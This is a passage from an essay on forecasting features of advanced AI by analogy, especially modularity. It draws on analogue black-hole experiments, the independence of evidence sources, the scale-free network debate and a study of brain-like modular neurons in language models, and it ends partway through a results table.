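A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a boundary called the event horizon. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity and calculated that black holes nevertheless glow faintly, as warm objects do. In a common but imprecise picture of this glow, called Hawking radiation, pairs of particles keep appearing in empty space and normally recombine at once, but if a pair forms beside the horizon, one particle can fall in while the other escapes.

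The glow is far too weak to measure. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, puts its temperature for a black hole with the mass of the sun at roughly a hundred-millionth of that of the microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the sky. He compares detecting it to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb. Smaller black holes would be hotter, but astronomers haven't found any small enough.

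There is also a theoretical reason to doubt Hawking's calculation. Light stretches as it climbs away from a horizon, so the radiation's wavelength gets shorter the further back it is traced towards its origin. The calculation relies on Hawking's equations even at wavelengths so short that physicists expect those equations to fail.

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying an imitation. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, describe a simple version with a loudspeaker under the drain of a bath. If the water runs down faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out. Physicists call this a dumb hole, in the sense of "mute". Sound in such a flow obeys an equation of the same form as the one Hawking used for a black hole, so his calculation predicts that a dumb hole will give off faint, heat-like sound. Nappo and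 Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, set out the parallel. In units that make the physical constants equal to 1, the two temperatures are

T = κ/2π for a black hole, and T = (1/2π) dv/dr for a dumb hole

Here κ is the strength of gravity at the horizon, and dv/dr is how quickly the fluid's speed changes with distance at the point where it reaches the speed of sound.

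The fluid has a similar problem with short wavelengths. Its equations treat it as continuous, so they fail at distances as short as the gaps between molecules. But physicists know a lot about molecules and can observe whether the sound appears anyway.

Several teams have looked for Hawking radiation in laboratory analogues of black holes. In 2011 one group reported part of the effect in surface waves on water. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Israel, reported the full quantum effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave collectively as a quantum system. He measured the link between partner particles on either side of the horizon. Nobody could do this at a black hole, because it would require observing the inside. Nobody had reproduced his result when Crowther and colleagues wrote their paper.

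Physicists disagreed about what Steinhauer had achieved. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) quotes him describing such work as experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, and the physicist Daniel Harlow replying that it "won't teach us anything about black holes".

### The argument from universality

In 2017 the philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that these experiments can confirm a hypothesis about black holes, meaning that they can make it more probable. Their argument starts with two models that have the same mathematical form, one describing the dumb hole and the other the black hole, each well enough. Experimenters can't observe the black hole's radiation, so they observe the dumb hole's and infer that the black hole radiates too.

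A shared mathematical form is not enough for this inference, because either model might fail at short wavelengths. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg therefore add a universality argument, an independent reason to think that the effect does not depend on the material. Physicists already accept universality near changes of phase, where some metals and fluids follow the same mathematical law although their atoms have little in common.

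The main universality argument for Hawking radiation comes from a 2005 calculation by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold. They replaced the untrustworthy physics at short wavelengths with a wide family of alternatives and found that, under certain conditions, the radiation barely changed. Experiments can add to this argument, because if the effect appears in water, in cold atoms and in light passing through glass, the material seems not to matter much.

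In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, Evans and Thébault (2019) distinguish robust effects from universal ones. An effect is robust if it survives changes to the fine detail of one kind of system, such as different arrangements of molecules in a fluid. It is universal if it also appears in systems of different kinds. If a modular brain stays modular when its neurons vary a little, that is evidence that modularity is robust, but forecasters who want to extend the finding to AI need evidence that it is universal.

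Defenders of the argument point out that ordinary experiments also involve inferring from one system to another. To learn how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat, researchers squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with lasers. They have no samples from the core, so they assume that iron there behaves like iron in the laboratory. A universality argument would justify inferring from dumb holes to black holes, just as the shared material justifies inferring from laboratory iron to the core. Dardashti and colleagues add that dumb-hole experiments produce new observations, so Bartha's objection that an analogy only rearranges what people already know does not apply to them.

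### The charge of circularity

Crowther and colleagues reply that the argument is circular. Hawking radiation follows from the standard model of a black hole, so anyone who assumes that this model describes real black holes well enough has already assumed that they radiate. An experiment on a dumb hole can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes a black hole.

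Crowther and colleagues contrast the black hole case with a pendulum and a simple electrical circuit, which obey the same equation. Physicists can use the circuit to learn about the pendulum because they can test both and check that the equation fits. With black holes, they can test only the fluid or gas used as the analogue. Crowther and colleagues still think the experiments are useful for exploring the model and for finding out how widely the effect occurs in fluids and gases.

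Dardashti and colleagues had put the argument in terms of probability, which requires weaker assumptions. They assume only that each model is more likely to be right if the universality argument holds. Detecting radiation from the dumb hole then raises the probability of the black-hole model. Crowther and colleagues answer that even this assumes a link between the two systems, which is the point in dispute. They object that enough laboratory work could make people more and more certain about black holes without their ever looking at one.

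They illustrate the complaint with consciousness. Suppose a functionalist thinks there is a 75% chance that anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, and a dualist puts the chance at 1%. Observing thousands of conscious people would then make both more confident that the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious. The dualist will object that observing people is irrelevant to the question.

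Evans and Thébault think the charge of circularity would count against all reasoning from evidence, since such reasoning always assumes that the hypothesis might be true. No evidence can raise a probability of zero. They accept that inferring from one material to another relies on a rule whose reliability is in doubt. But people can test that rule on pairs of observable systems, by using one material to predict an effect in another and then checking the prediction.

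The main example is the inside of stars. Light produced by the nuclear reactions in a star's core travels only about a centimetre before it interacts with the surrounding matter, so nobody can see the core directly. Physicists still worked out which reactions take place there. They measured reaction rates in particle accelerators and compared them with the ages of stars and the abundance of elements in space. Later they detected neutrinos, which escape from the core almost unhindered. The neutrino count matched the theory only after physicists discovered that neutrinos change type on the way.

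The example shows that people can learn about something they can't see, but it is a weaker precedent for dumb holes than Evans and Thébault suggest. Protons in an accelerator are the same kind of thing as protons in a star, whereas flowing water is not curved space. Evans and Thébault call this a difference of degree. They also argue that if it is legitimate to reason from the observable to the unobservable, and from one material to another, then it is legitimate to do both at once. That seems right, but doing both is riskier than doing either alone. If each step had an 80% chance of being sound and the risks were independent, there would be a 64% chance that both were sound.

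Nappo and Cangiotti don't accept the charge of circularity, but they think the universality argument supports much less than its defenders claim, because Unruh and Schützhold's result is conditional. It requires, among other things, that the shortest waves start in their lowest energy state. Unruh and Schützhold described exceptions that seemed physically realistic, and left open whether black holes meet the conditions. Yet Dardashti and colleagues start by giving universality a probability above one half. Nappo and Cangiotti would treat dumb holes as modest evidence about black holes, much as medical researchers treat a drug's effects on mice as modest evidence about its effects on people.

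Even supporters of analogue experiments concede that much depends on universality. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), a book on experiments that use one quantum system to study another, acknowledges that its account will look like "theft over honest toil" to anyone who doubts universality arguments.

### How much one source can show

A small calculation helps to separate what is right in the objection from what is wrong. Let u be the probability that the source and the target behave alike in some respect, whatever they consist of. If they don't, suppose that the source tells us nothing and the target has the feature with probability 0.5. Once someone has seen the feature in the source, its probability in the target is

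u × 1 + (1 − u) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5u

The probability is 0.6 if u is 0.2 and 0.95 if u is 0.9. The observation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what people believed about universality beforehand.

Seeing the feature in this one source does not raise u. If u is 0.2, then in 1,000 imagined cases the source and target behave alike in 200 and are unrelated in 800. If the source has the feature in half of each group, seeing it narrows the possibilities to 500 cases, 100 from the first group and 400 from the second. The two systems behave alike in 100 of those 500, so u is still 0.2. The target has the feature in all of those 100 cases and in half of the other 400, which is 300 of the 500, so the probability that the target has the feature is 0.6.

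Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that an experiment on a source can't by itself establish that the source represents the target. But the reasoning isn't circular, because a person who starts with u at 0.2 learns something. It also doesn't compel the dualist to accept the conclusion, since if his u is 0.01, the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.505.

The calculation assumed that the source was equally likely to have the feature whether or not it resembled the target, which is open to dispute. Dardashti and colleagues assume instead that the source's model is more likely to be right if universality holds. Suppose the feature appears in the source 80% of the time when the systems behave alike and 50% of the time when they don't. Of the 1,000 cases, that leaves 160 where they behave alike and 400 where they don't, so u rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. The Dardashti assumption is reasonable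 for dumb holes, because universality implies that the sound will survive the failure of the fluid equations, and without universality the sound might well have vanished.

It is much less reasonable for brains. Wiring uses material and energy, which is a reason to expect modules in brains whether or not AI has anything in common with them, so finding the modules is little evidence about u. Dardashti and colleagues prove a related result, that physicists learn less about the target from experiments on a source they already understand well. By their reckoning, physicists would learn more about black holes from an experiment with superfluid helium-3 than from one with a Bose-Einstein condensate, whose physics is better known.

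They also find that each additional kind of source helps less, and that under plausible starting assumptions even a very large number would not settle the question. Evans and Thébault agree that no number of successful experiments of this kind could lead someone who thinks universality unlikely to regard Hawking radiation as well supported.

### What would make modularity universal

To make a universality argument for modularity, someone would have to state conditions under which a system becomes modular whether it consists of neurons, logic circuits or artificial weights, and whether evolution or gradient descent shaped it, and then show that advanced AI will meet those conditions. Unruh and Schützhold stated conditions under which Hawking radiation occurs regardless of the underlying physics, but nobody has shown that black holes meet them.

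None of the results described so far does both for AI.

| Candidate | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Costly connections | Simulated evolution, and artificial networks with an added penalty | Ordinary training has no such cost |
| Changing goals | Simulated circuits and networks | The result depends on how the connections change |
| Poggio's result on functions built from smaller functions | Any method of training | It favours networks with many layers, which need not be modular |
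| Simon's result on near-decomposability | Any system of the kind he described with weak links between its groups | It doesn't say which systems will have weak links |

The dependence on how connections change is the most damaging of these gaps, because universality means that such details make no difference. A defender could limit the claim to systems whose connections change in proportion to their strength, but that would exclude ordinary gradient descent.

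Simon's result comes closest to the physicists' standard because it holds whatever the groups consist of. It could help someone predict the behaviour of an AI system already known to be nearly decomposable, but it can't show that developers will build such a system.

Without a universality argument, a close likeness may show only how something could work. An oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating liquid can move across the surface, steered by the waves it makes. Researchers have reported that such droplets imitate several kinds of quantum behaviour, although others have had trouble reproducing some of the results. *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (Evans and Thébault, 2020) concludes that the droplets illustrate how a wave could guide a particle but do not confirm that this happens in quantum systems. The brain may likewise illustrate how intelligence could arise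 from specialised parts. Engineers can use such an illustration, but it is little help in forecasting what they will build.

### Testing one generation at a time

Nobody can yet examine the most advanced future AI systems, but researchers can examine each generation as it arrives and compare it with what the analogy predicted, which they cannot do with black holes.

*How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault, 2021) discusses similar cases in physics, where people can measure a system under some conditions but not others. One such system is a grid of tiny superconducting islands. Atoms held in place by laser light follow the same model as the grid under suitable conditions and are much easier to control, so physicists want to use them to study behaviour that they can't easily measure in the grid.

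Evans and colleagues base the inference on three premises: quantum theory applies to the grid throughout the range of interest, experiments on the grid confirm the model in part of that range, and physicists have theoretical reasons to expect the model to hold in the rest. They argue that these premises support a stronger conclusion than experiments on a dumb hole can, because they include direct evidence about the target.

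AI researchers can get direct evidence by testing current models, and they have some reasons to expect a pattern to continue, such as the lasting need to save computation. But they have no well-tested general theory, comparable to quantum theory, that predicts which features of a trained network will persist as it becomes more capable, so their extrapolation is weaker.

Unlike observing the source, testing the target raises u. Leaving aside what researchers have found in real models, suppose brains have some form of modularity and u starts at 0.2. If AI resembles brains in this respect, each new generation of AI will have this modularity. If not, each has it with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each generation found to have it then doubles the odds of resemblance.

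| Generations examined, all with the feature | u | Probability that the next one has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On these assumptions, a single generation without the feature would reduce u to zero. So the analogy leads to a falsifiable prediction, and people can test it without waiting for advanced AI.

The table probably overstates how quickly the evidence accumulates. Developers reuse designs, so four modular generations might reflect one engineering decision unrelated to brains. In that case, the earlier generations would still be a good guide to the next, but the brain would not. Even if the resemblance is real, the brain becomes less useful for prediction with each row, because people can increasingly predict new AI systems from earlier ones.

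Predicting a new system's features from earlier systems works only while the new system resembles the old ones in whatever produces those features. If developers switched to a different training method, they would be like physicists applying a model outside the range where anyone has tested it. Until they could examine the first systems trained the new way, data from earlier systems would be weaker evidence than it looks.

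## The case for combining many sources, and whether they are independent

Brains, firms and machines each differ from advanced AI in ways that may be critical, and nobody has established that what holds for them holds for AI. Pluralists reply that several poor sources can support a conclusion if they agree. Whether this reply works depends mostly on why the sources agree, because agreement adds no evidence when it comes from a shared origin, as when ten newspapers carry the same agency report.

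### Agreement among imperfect guides

Ammann, who favours studying intelligence in the wild, argues for drawing on many analogies in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview about her work. She compares analogies to maps, which are always imperfect. If several perspectives suggest that AI will have feature A and only one suggests feature B, she has more confidence in A, especially if the perspectives are independent. She would still distrust each analogy on its own. Modularity is one of the features she thinks worth comparing. Brains are modular and evolution seems to select for modularity, while social scientists ask the related question of why firms have boundaries at all when they could hire a contractor for every job.

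Archaeologists often argue this way. The philosopher Alison Wylie compares good archaeological arguments to cables, which can hold after losing a strand, unlike chains, which break if one link fails. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of the historical sciences, similarly defends combining several moderately good arguments when nobody can get a conclusive one. For the marked Moche pots, the habits of living potters are one strand. If excavators also found many different marks around each kiln but only one mark in each house, that would be another strand, with different weaknesses.

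The usual textbook analogical argument has only one source, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawyers constantly reason from several. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable when a customer fell ill from ginger beer that had a dead snail in it, because she'd had no chance to examine the bottle's contents. Judges extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not extend it to a defective crane, because the injured workman could have examined it and knew about the fault. The crane case helps to show which feature matters. The lift case adds less support than it seems to, because its judges were following the 1932 decision.

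Biology has a clearer example of independent evidence. Bats and birds both have wings, but their last common ancestor couldn't fly, so flight evolved separately in each. Their wings therefore count as two independent cases, which is good evidence that wings suit a problem any flying animal has to solve. Both wings also contain one upper-arm bone and two forearm bones, but bats and birds inherited those bones from the same walking ancestor, so the shared bones count as only one case and are little evidence about flight.

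Sources can be independent even if they face the same pressures. Bats and birds evolved flight separately, though both face the same air and gravity. The case for combining sources likewise relies on brains, firms and AI facing a common pressure. Counting two sources separately overstates the evidence if one got the feature from the other, or if both got it from a third.

### What independence is worth

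Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 0.3 that advanced AI will be modular, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then considers brains, firms and machines, and judges that each of them triples the odds. If the three are independent, she can multiply:

(3/7) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/7

Odds of 81 to 7 are a probability of 81/88, or 0.92. If all three sources repeat one piece of evidence, she can triple the odds only once. That makes them 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or 0.56.

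She usually won't know which of these situations she is in. Suppose each source would be modular with probability 0.9 if modularity is a general principle that extends to AI, and with probability 0.3 if it isn't. If it isn't, three independent sources would all be modular only 2.7% of the time, but three copies of a single source would all be modular 30% of the time. Even a small chance of copying therefore weakens the evidence considerably.

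| Chance that the three sources are copies of one | Probability that advanced AI will be modular |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.56 |

Adding more sources may not help. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability that the principle is true is 0.64 when ten sources all agree, which is lower than when three do. Ten independent sources would probably have disagreed at least once even if the principle were true, so complete agreement suggests copying. An exception such as the ribosome, which has few clear modules, should slightly reassure a pluralist.

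The factor of three is also generous, because it holds only if each source is relevant to AI, which the sceptics deny. The calculation shows only how much of the pluralist's confidence depends on the sources being independent, given her other assumptions.

### Firms, products and the people in them

Firms consist of people, so they are not wholly independent of brains. Managers divide up work because their attention is limited. If that limit comes from the human brain, then a firm's departments are partly an effect of how brains work, and a forecaster who counts brains and firms as two cases counts some of the same evidence twice.

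Machines may not be an independent source of evidence either. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to design systems that copy their own lines of communication, a claim now known as Conway's law. He described a group of eight people who had to write two compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run. Five people worked on one compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the other, which ran in three.

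Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested Conway's law in a 2012 study of software. They compared pairs of programs that did the same job, one written by a company whose developers worked closely together and the other by a scattered open-source community. They measured how far a change in one part of a program could spread to the other parts. In every pair the open-source program was more modular, sometimes several times more. This fits Conway's law, although the cause could also run the other way, since volunteers may find it easier to join a project whose code is already in separate pieces.

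In 2016, Lyra Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the law and found that links between people usually match links between the parts they work on, both within firms and across industries. There were exceptions. Some firms deliberately design a modular product while keeping its developers in close contact, and others build close relationships with outside suppliers. Most open collaborative projects also did not fit the pattern, because contributors with no shared employer or office still worked on closely connected parts with the help of digital tools. This does not contradict the earlier study, because a scattered community can write a program that is more modular than a company's but still has many connections between parts written by people who have never met.

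So limits on human attention can shape a firm, and the firm can shape its product. To that extent, the three sources in the specimen argument amount to one. But they are still partly independent. Engineers would want parts that are easy to repair however their company was organised, and the resources that wiring uses in a brain are a separate constraint from the limit on what a person can attend to.

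These separate causes make the sources more independent, but they also mean that each source is evidence about AI only if its own cause acts in AI. The comparison with wings fails here because bats and birds have wings for the same reason.

The pluralist's best reply is that a feature with many causes is more likely to arise. If three unrelated pressures all lead to modules, a fourth may well do so in AI, even if nobody has identified it yet. This is a reasonable argument for somewhat raising the starting probability that AI will be modular. It would be much stronger if researchers had listed the pressures first and then checked how many lead to modules, but they started with modular systems and looked for explanations.

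Some forecasters might add today's language models as a further source. Čevora's objection, that engineers may have built in the likeness to brains, applies to these models too. The models also learn from human text, which people divide into parts, such as chapters in books and functions in programs. If language models turn out to be organised like brains, as some researchers claim, part of the likeness may come from the text or the design.

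Sources that aren't independent might still be a good guide to advanced AI. If developers keep training AI on human text, whatever today's models learn from it will probably reach their successors too. Two sources confirm each other less if one copied the other, but if advanced AI copies a source, that is a reason to expect it to resemble that source. This reason would disappear if developers turned to systems that learn without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did.

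### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met this difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of some 350 societies and argued that certain customs of marriage and descent go together. Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of the societies were independent, and anthropologists still call this difficulty Galton's problem. Neighbouring peoples copy each other, and related peoples inherit customs from common ancestors. If twenty villages build round houses and trace descent through the mother because all twenty were founded from one older village, they provide only one case of the two customs occurring together.

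One remedy is to choose societies that have had little contact with each other. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White drew up a sample of 186 societies from different cultural regions for this purpose. Another remedy is to reconstruct how the societies are related, often from their languages, and count how many times a custom arose instead of how many societies have it now.

A forecaster can likewise count independent origins instead of individual systems. Human, chimpanzee and mouse brains are variations on one inherited plan, so together they are closer to one case than to three. Armies, ministries and companies are not fully independent either, because they have borrowed methods of organisation from each other for centuries. The octopus is a better addition because its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Its nervous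 system is also arranged differently from ours, with most of its neurons in its arms, which can carry out some movements without direction from the brain.

Ant colonies are also free of human influence. Their workers divide up tasks, but no ant gives orders, and the queen mainly lays eggs. Ant colonies therefore support the claim that complex systems divide their work, but count against the claim that such systems need a chain of command.

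The field of "Diverse Intelligence" already collects such cases, studying living organisms, robots, cyborgs and other artificial systems together (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026). A wide range of sources helps most if researchers decide what counts as a module before they look at each one. Otherwise the same loose description may fit all of them, and their agreement will come from the description.

### Systems that escape notice

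Even sources with separate origins can mislead if people examine only the ones that are convenient to study. Simon used his parable of the watchmakers to explain why hierarchies should be common, but he also saw another possible reason that we find so many. He wrote that complex systems without hierarchy might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't.

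This selection effect could be large. Suppose half of all complex systems are modular, and scientists succeed in describing 80% of the modular ones but only 20% of the non-modular ones. Out of every 100 systems, they would describe 40 modular ones and 10 non-modular ones. Four-fifths of the systems they describe would then be modular, compared with half of all systems.

This bias weakens the evidence from sources even when they are fully independent of each other. Suppose it gives a source that reaches the textbooks a 95% chance of being modular if modularity is a general principle and an 80% chance if it isn't. Each source then multiplies the odds by about 1.19 instead of 3, and three independent sources raise the forecaster's probability from 0.3 to only 0.42.

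The bias also affects AI directly. People design most software so that others can maintain it, but nobody has to maintain the weights of a trained network by hand. Training may therefore produce the kind of system that is missing from the textbooks. Better tools for studying tangled systems would reduce the bias, and AI might supply some of them.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists have had a long argument about a structure that seemed to appear everywhere. The structure concerns how many connections each node has, which they call its degree. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k follows a power law:

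p(k) ∝ k^(−α)

If α is 3, nodes with 20 connections are an eighth as common as nodes with 10, and the same ratio holds for any other doubling, such as from 1,000 connections to 2,000. A network like this has many poorly connected nodes and a few enormous hubs.

Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made the idea famous in 1999 with *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. They found the pattern in three real networks and proposed preferential attachment as a shared cause. As a network grows, new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. For example, a new website is likely to link to popular ones. They concluded that the development of large networks follows principles that "go beyond the particulars of the individual systems". Within a few years, many other researchers had reported scale-free networks in biology, technology and society.

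This seemed to give the pluralist many different sources, one structure and a proposed mechanism, but researchers had usually examined the sources in the same lenient way. They plotted the degrees on logarithmic scales and looked for a straight line, so the results were not independent confirmations. In *me and power laws*, Holme (2018) recalls the methods of the time as sketchy and blunt. He thinks the real mistake was to claim that they established exact relationships.

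Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied a stricter test to 928 sets of network data. They fitted a power law to each network's well-connected nodes, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other curves. Some data sets contained several networks, so the requirements also specified how many had to pass. Most of the categories overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

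| Evidence for scale-free structure | Share of data sets |
|---|---|
| None, direct or indirect | 49% |
| No other curve fits better, though the power law itself may fit badly | 46% |
| A power law is plausible for at least half of the networks in the set | 29% |
| It is also plausible over at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| In addition, α is between 2 and 3 and no other curve fits better | 10% |
| The same, for nearly all the networks in the set | 4% |

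The log-normal, a rival curve that also allows for a few very large hubs but is not scale-free, fitted as well as the power law or better in 88% of the data sets. The results also varied by field. No social network reached either of the top two categories, while 28% of technological networks reached the second highest. Broido and Clauset concluded that no single mechanism explains the variety.

Galton's question applies to this test too. Networks of fungi and slime moulds made up 28% of the collection, or about 260 data sets, and none of them was scale-free. The social networks included many from one collection of Facebook data and many linking directors of Norwegian companies. When Broido and Clauset excluded the fungal networks, the share in the top category rose only from 4% to 5%, but the share for which a power law was at least plausible rose from 29% to 40%. Their main conclusion still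 holds, but the exact percentages depend on which networks researchers happened to have collected.

Barabási had already answered an earlier version of the paper in *Love is All You Need* (2018), where he pointed out how badly a purely random network matches the Internet, the proteins of yeast, email and scientific citations. This is a good argument against the view that real networks are purely random, but not against the view that they are log-normal, because a log-normal network isn't random in that sense either. He also argued that the test failed conceptually and technically. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) raised a narrower technical objection, that nobody knows how much data the method needs before its results become accurate.

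Other critics thought the definition was too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compared the demand for a pure power law to expecting falling objects on Earth to behave as if there were no air. They allowed an extra factor that changes slowly as k grows:

p(k) = ℓ(k) k^(−γ)

Here γ corresponds to α, and ℓ(k) accounts for deviations from a pure power law. Even preferential attachment needs ℓ(k), because in the basic model p(k) is proportional to 1/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], which is close to a power law only for well-connected nodes. Nodes with 10 connections are about 6.3 times rarer than nodes with 5, while nodes with 1,000 are almost exactly 8 times rarer than nodes with 500, as the power law predicts.

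With this looser definition, Voitalov and colleagues studied 115 networks and classed 49% of those with undirected connections as power-law networks. They acknowledged that one of the cut-offs behind this figure was arbitrary. They also showed that no statistical test can decide whether a finite set of data comes from a power law in their sense, because ℓ(k) can take any shape up to some very large degree. Their definition is more realistic than the strict one but much harder to refute.

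Network size is a further problem. No node can have more connections than there are other nodes, so the largest hubs in a finite network are smaller than the power law predicts. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, allowed for this by taking random samples of a quarter, a half and three-quarters of each network's nodes. If a network is scale-free, the results for all the sizes should fall on a single curve after rescaling. Of about 200 networks, many passed, including networks of interacting proteins and of linked web pages, but transport networks and some social networks did not. Sampling also introduces distortions, because part of a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free (*Extended Scale-Free Networks*, 2019). Serafino and colleagues therefore left the poorly connected nodes out of the comparison.

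Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, explains that the two sides disagreed because they meant different things by "scale-free network". One side means an ideal that a growing network would approach if it grew forever, while the other means a property of the finite networks people can measure. Both can be right by their own definition. But neither side's results support the early view that nearly every network follows one pattern, since even the defenders found large groups of exceptions.

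The choice of definition matters most when people predict behaviour. According to a well-known result, a disease can always spread widely in a scale-free network with an exponent below three, however slightly contagious it is. Holme notes that this is exactly true only for infinite networks. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can still be useful for some calculations about epidemics, because large hubs have much the same effect whether or not they follow a power law. Other results depend on how extreme the hubs become as a network grows, and those may apply to few real networks. It is a mistake to use the loose definition to show that scale-free networks are common, then use a theorem about the strict kind to predict what they will do. Someone who finds modular wiring in AI and promises that people can inspect it part by part makes the same mistake.

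No one has tested modularity as severely across so many fields. Broido and Clauset suggest using large collections of networks to check other popular claims, including that most networks divide into communities and that most are hierarchical. A test of modularity would need a definition chosen in advance and a sample that isn't dominated by a few families of networks. It would also need a comparison with random networks of the same size and density, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find apparent groups even in random networks. If the collection included trained neural networks, researchers could see directly whether those networks resemble brains, transport networks or neither.

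## Whether language models are organised like brains

Researchers have begun to measure modularity in trained language models. Developers do not normally set aside parts of a language model for grammar, arithmetic or social reasoning. If training produces such parts anyway, Čevora's objection that engineers built in the resemblance to brains is much weaker.

The older evidence for a resemblance was mostly that activity inside a language model helps predict activity in the brain of a person reading the same sentences. But *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) points out that researchers often use one set of model features for every brain region and then summarise the results across regions. A good overall score therefore doesn't show that the model divides its work as the brain does. Researchers have also looked directly for specialised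 parts, as Csordás and colleagues did in 2020, but most of this early work covered few abilities and did not compare them with the brain's divisions.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far. Neuroscientists have found that language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people rely mainly on different networks of brain regions. Han and colleagues assembled eight language tasks, 20 formal tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical tasks and nine social tasks. They tested whether tasks that share a network in the brain also share neurons in a language model.

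Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one pair, the problems are 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. In another, the model has to say how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. To test whether a neuron matters for a task, researchers could run the model on one problem, give that neuron the activity it has on the other problem, and see how far the answer shifts. But the six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind studied, so testing them one at a time would take far too long.

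Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once. Each neuron gets a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. Suppose a neuron has activity 3 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both sentences or has no influence on the verb. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, so its estimates can be wrong for large changes.

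For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering program given only the overlaps came close to recovering the four domains. Its agreement with them was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

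If each task has a set of 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 460 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 from two million neurons would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, but even two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of theirs. The model has recognisable groups of neurons, but no sharp boundaries between them.

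Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, though many language neurons also appear in early ones, so the groups do not correspond to layers, which Salatiello counted as modules. Han and colleagues suggest that the model first parses the language and then reasons about the problem. They call this a processing hierarchy, but it is an order of steps and involves neither nesting nor command. The overlaps show some sign of nesting, because arithmetic tasks share neurons with each other and, to a lesser extent, with tasks about computer code.

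### Interfering with the neurons

Attribution patching only estimates which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues also tested them by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative problem, which has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

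| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Points lost on other tasks in the same domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 also gives equal weight to every pair of tasks, and about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain come from formal reasoning. Several of those tasks are very similar, such as sums written in digits and the same kind of sums written in words. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within a domain is about 19 points, which is still much larger than the loss across domains.

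The size of the loss also depends on the method of ablation. Brain damage removes neurons, but it doesn't make them signal the wrong answer, as this form of ablation does. In one model, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero or to their average activity, which is closer to brain damage. The losses within a domain then shrank to between 1.5 and 8.5 points. They were still larger than the losses in other domains, so the effect remained selective, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons. That may be because they make up only 0.1% of the model.

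Counting more neurons weakens the pattern. The ablation figures below come from that same model and weight each domain equally, while the overlaps are averages across all six.

| Share of neurons counted | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
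| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

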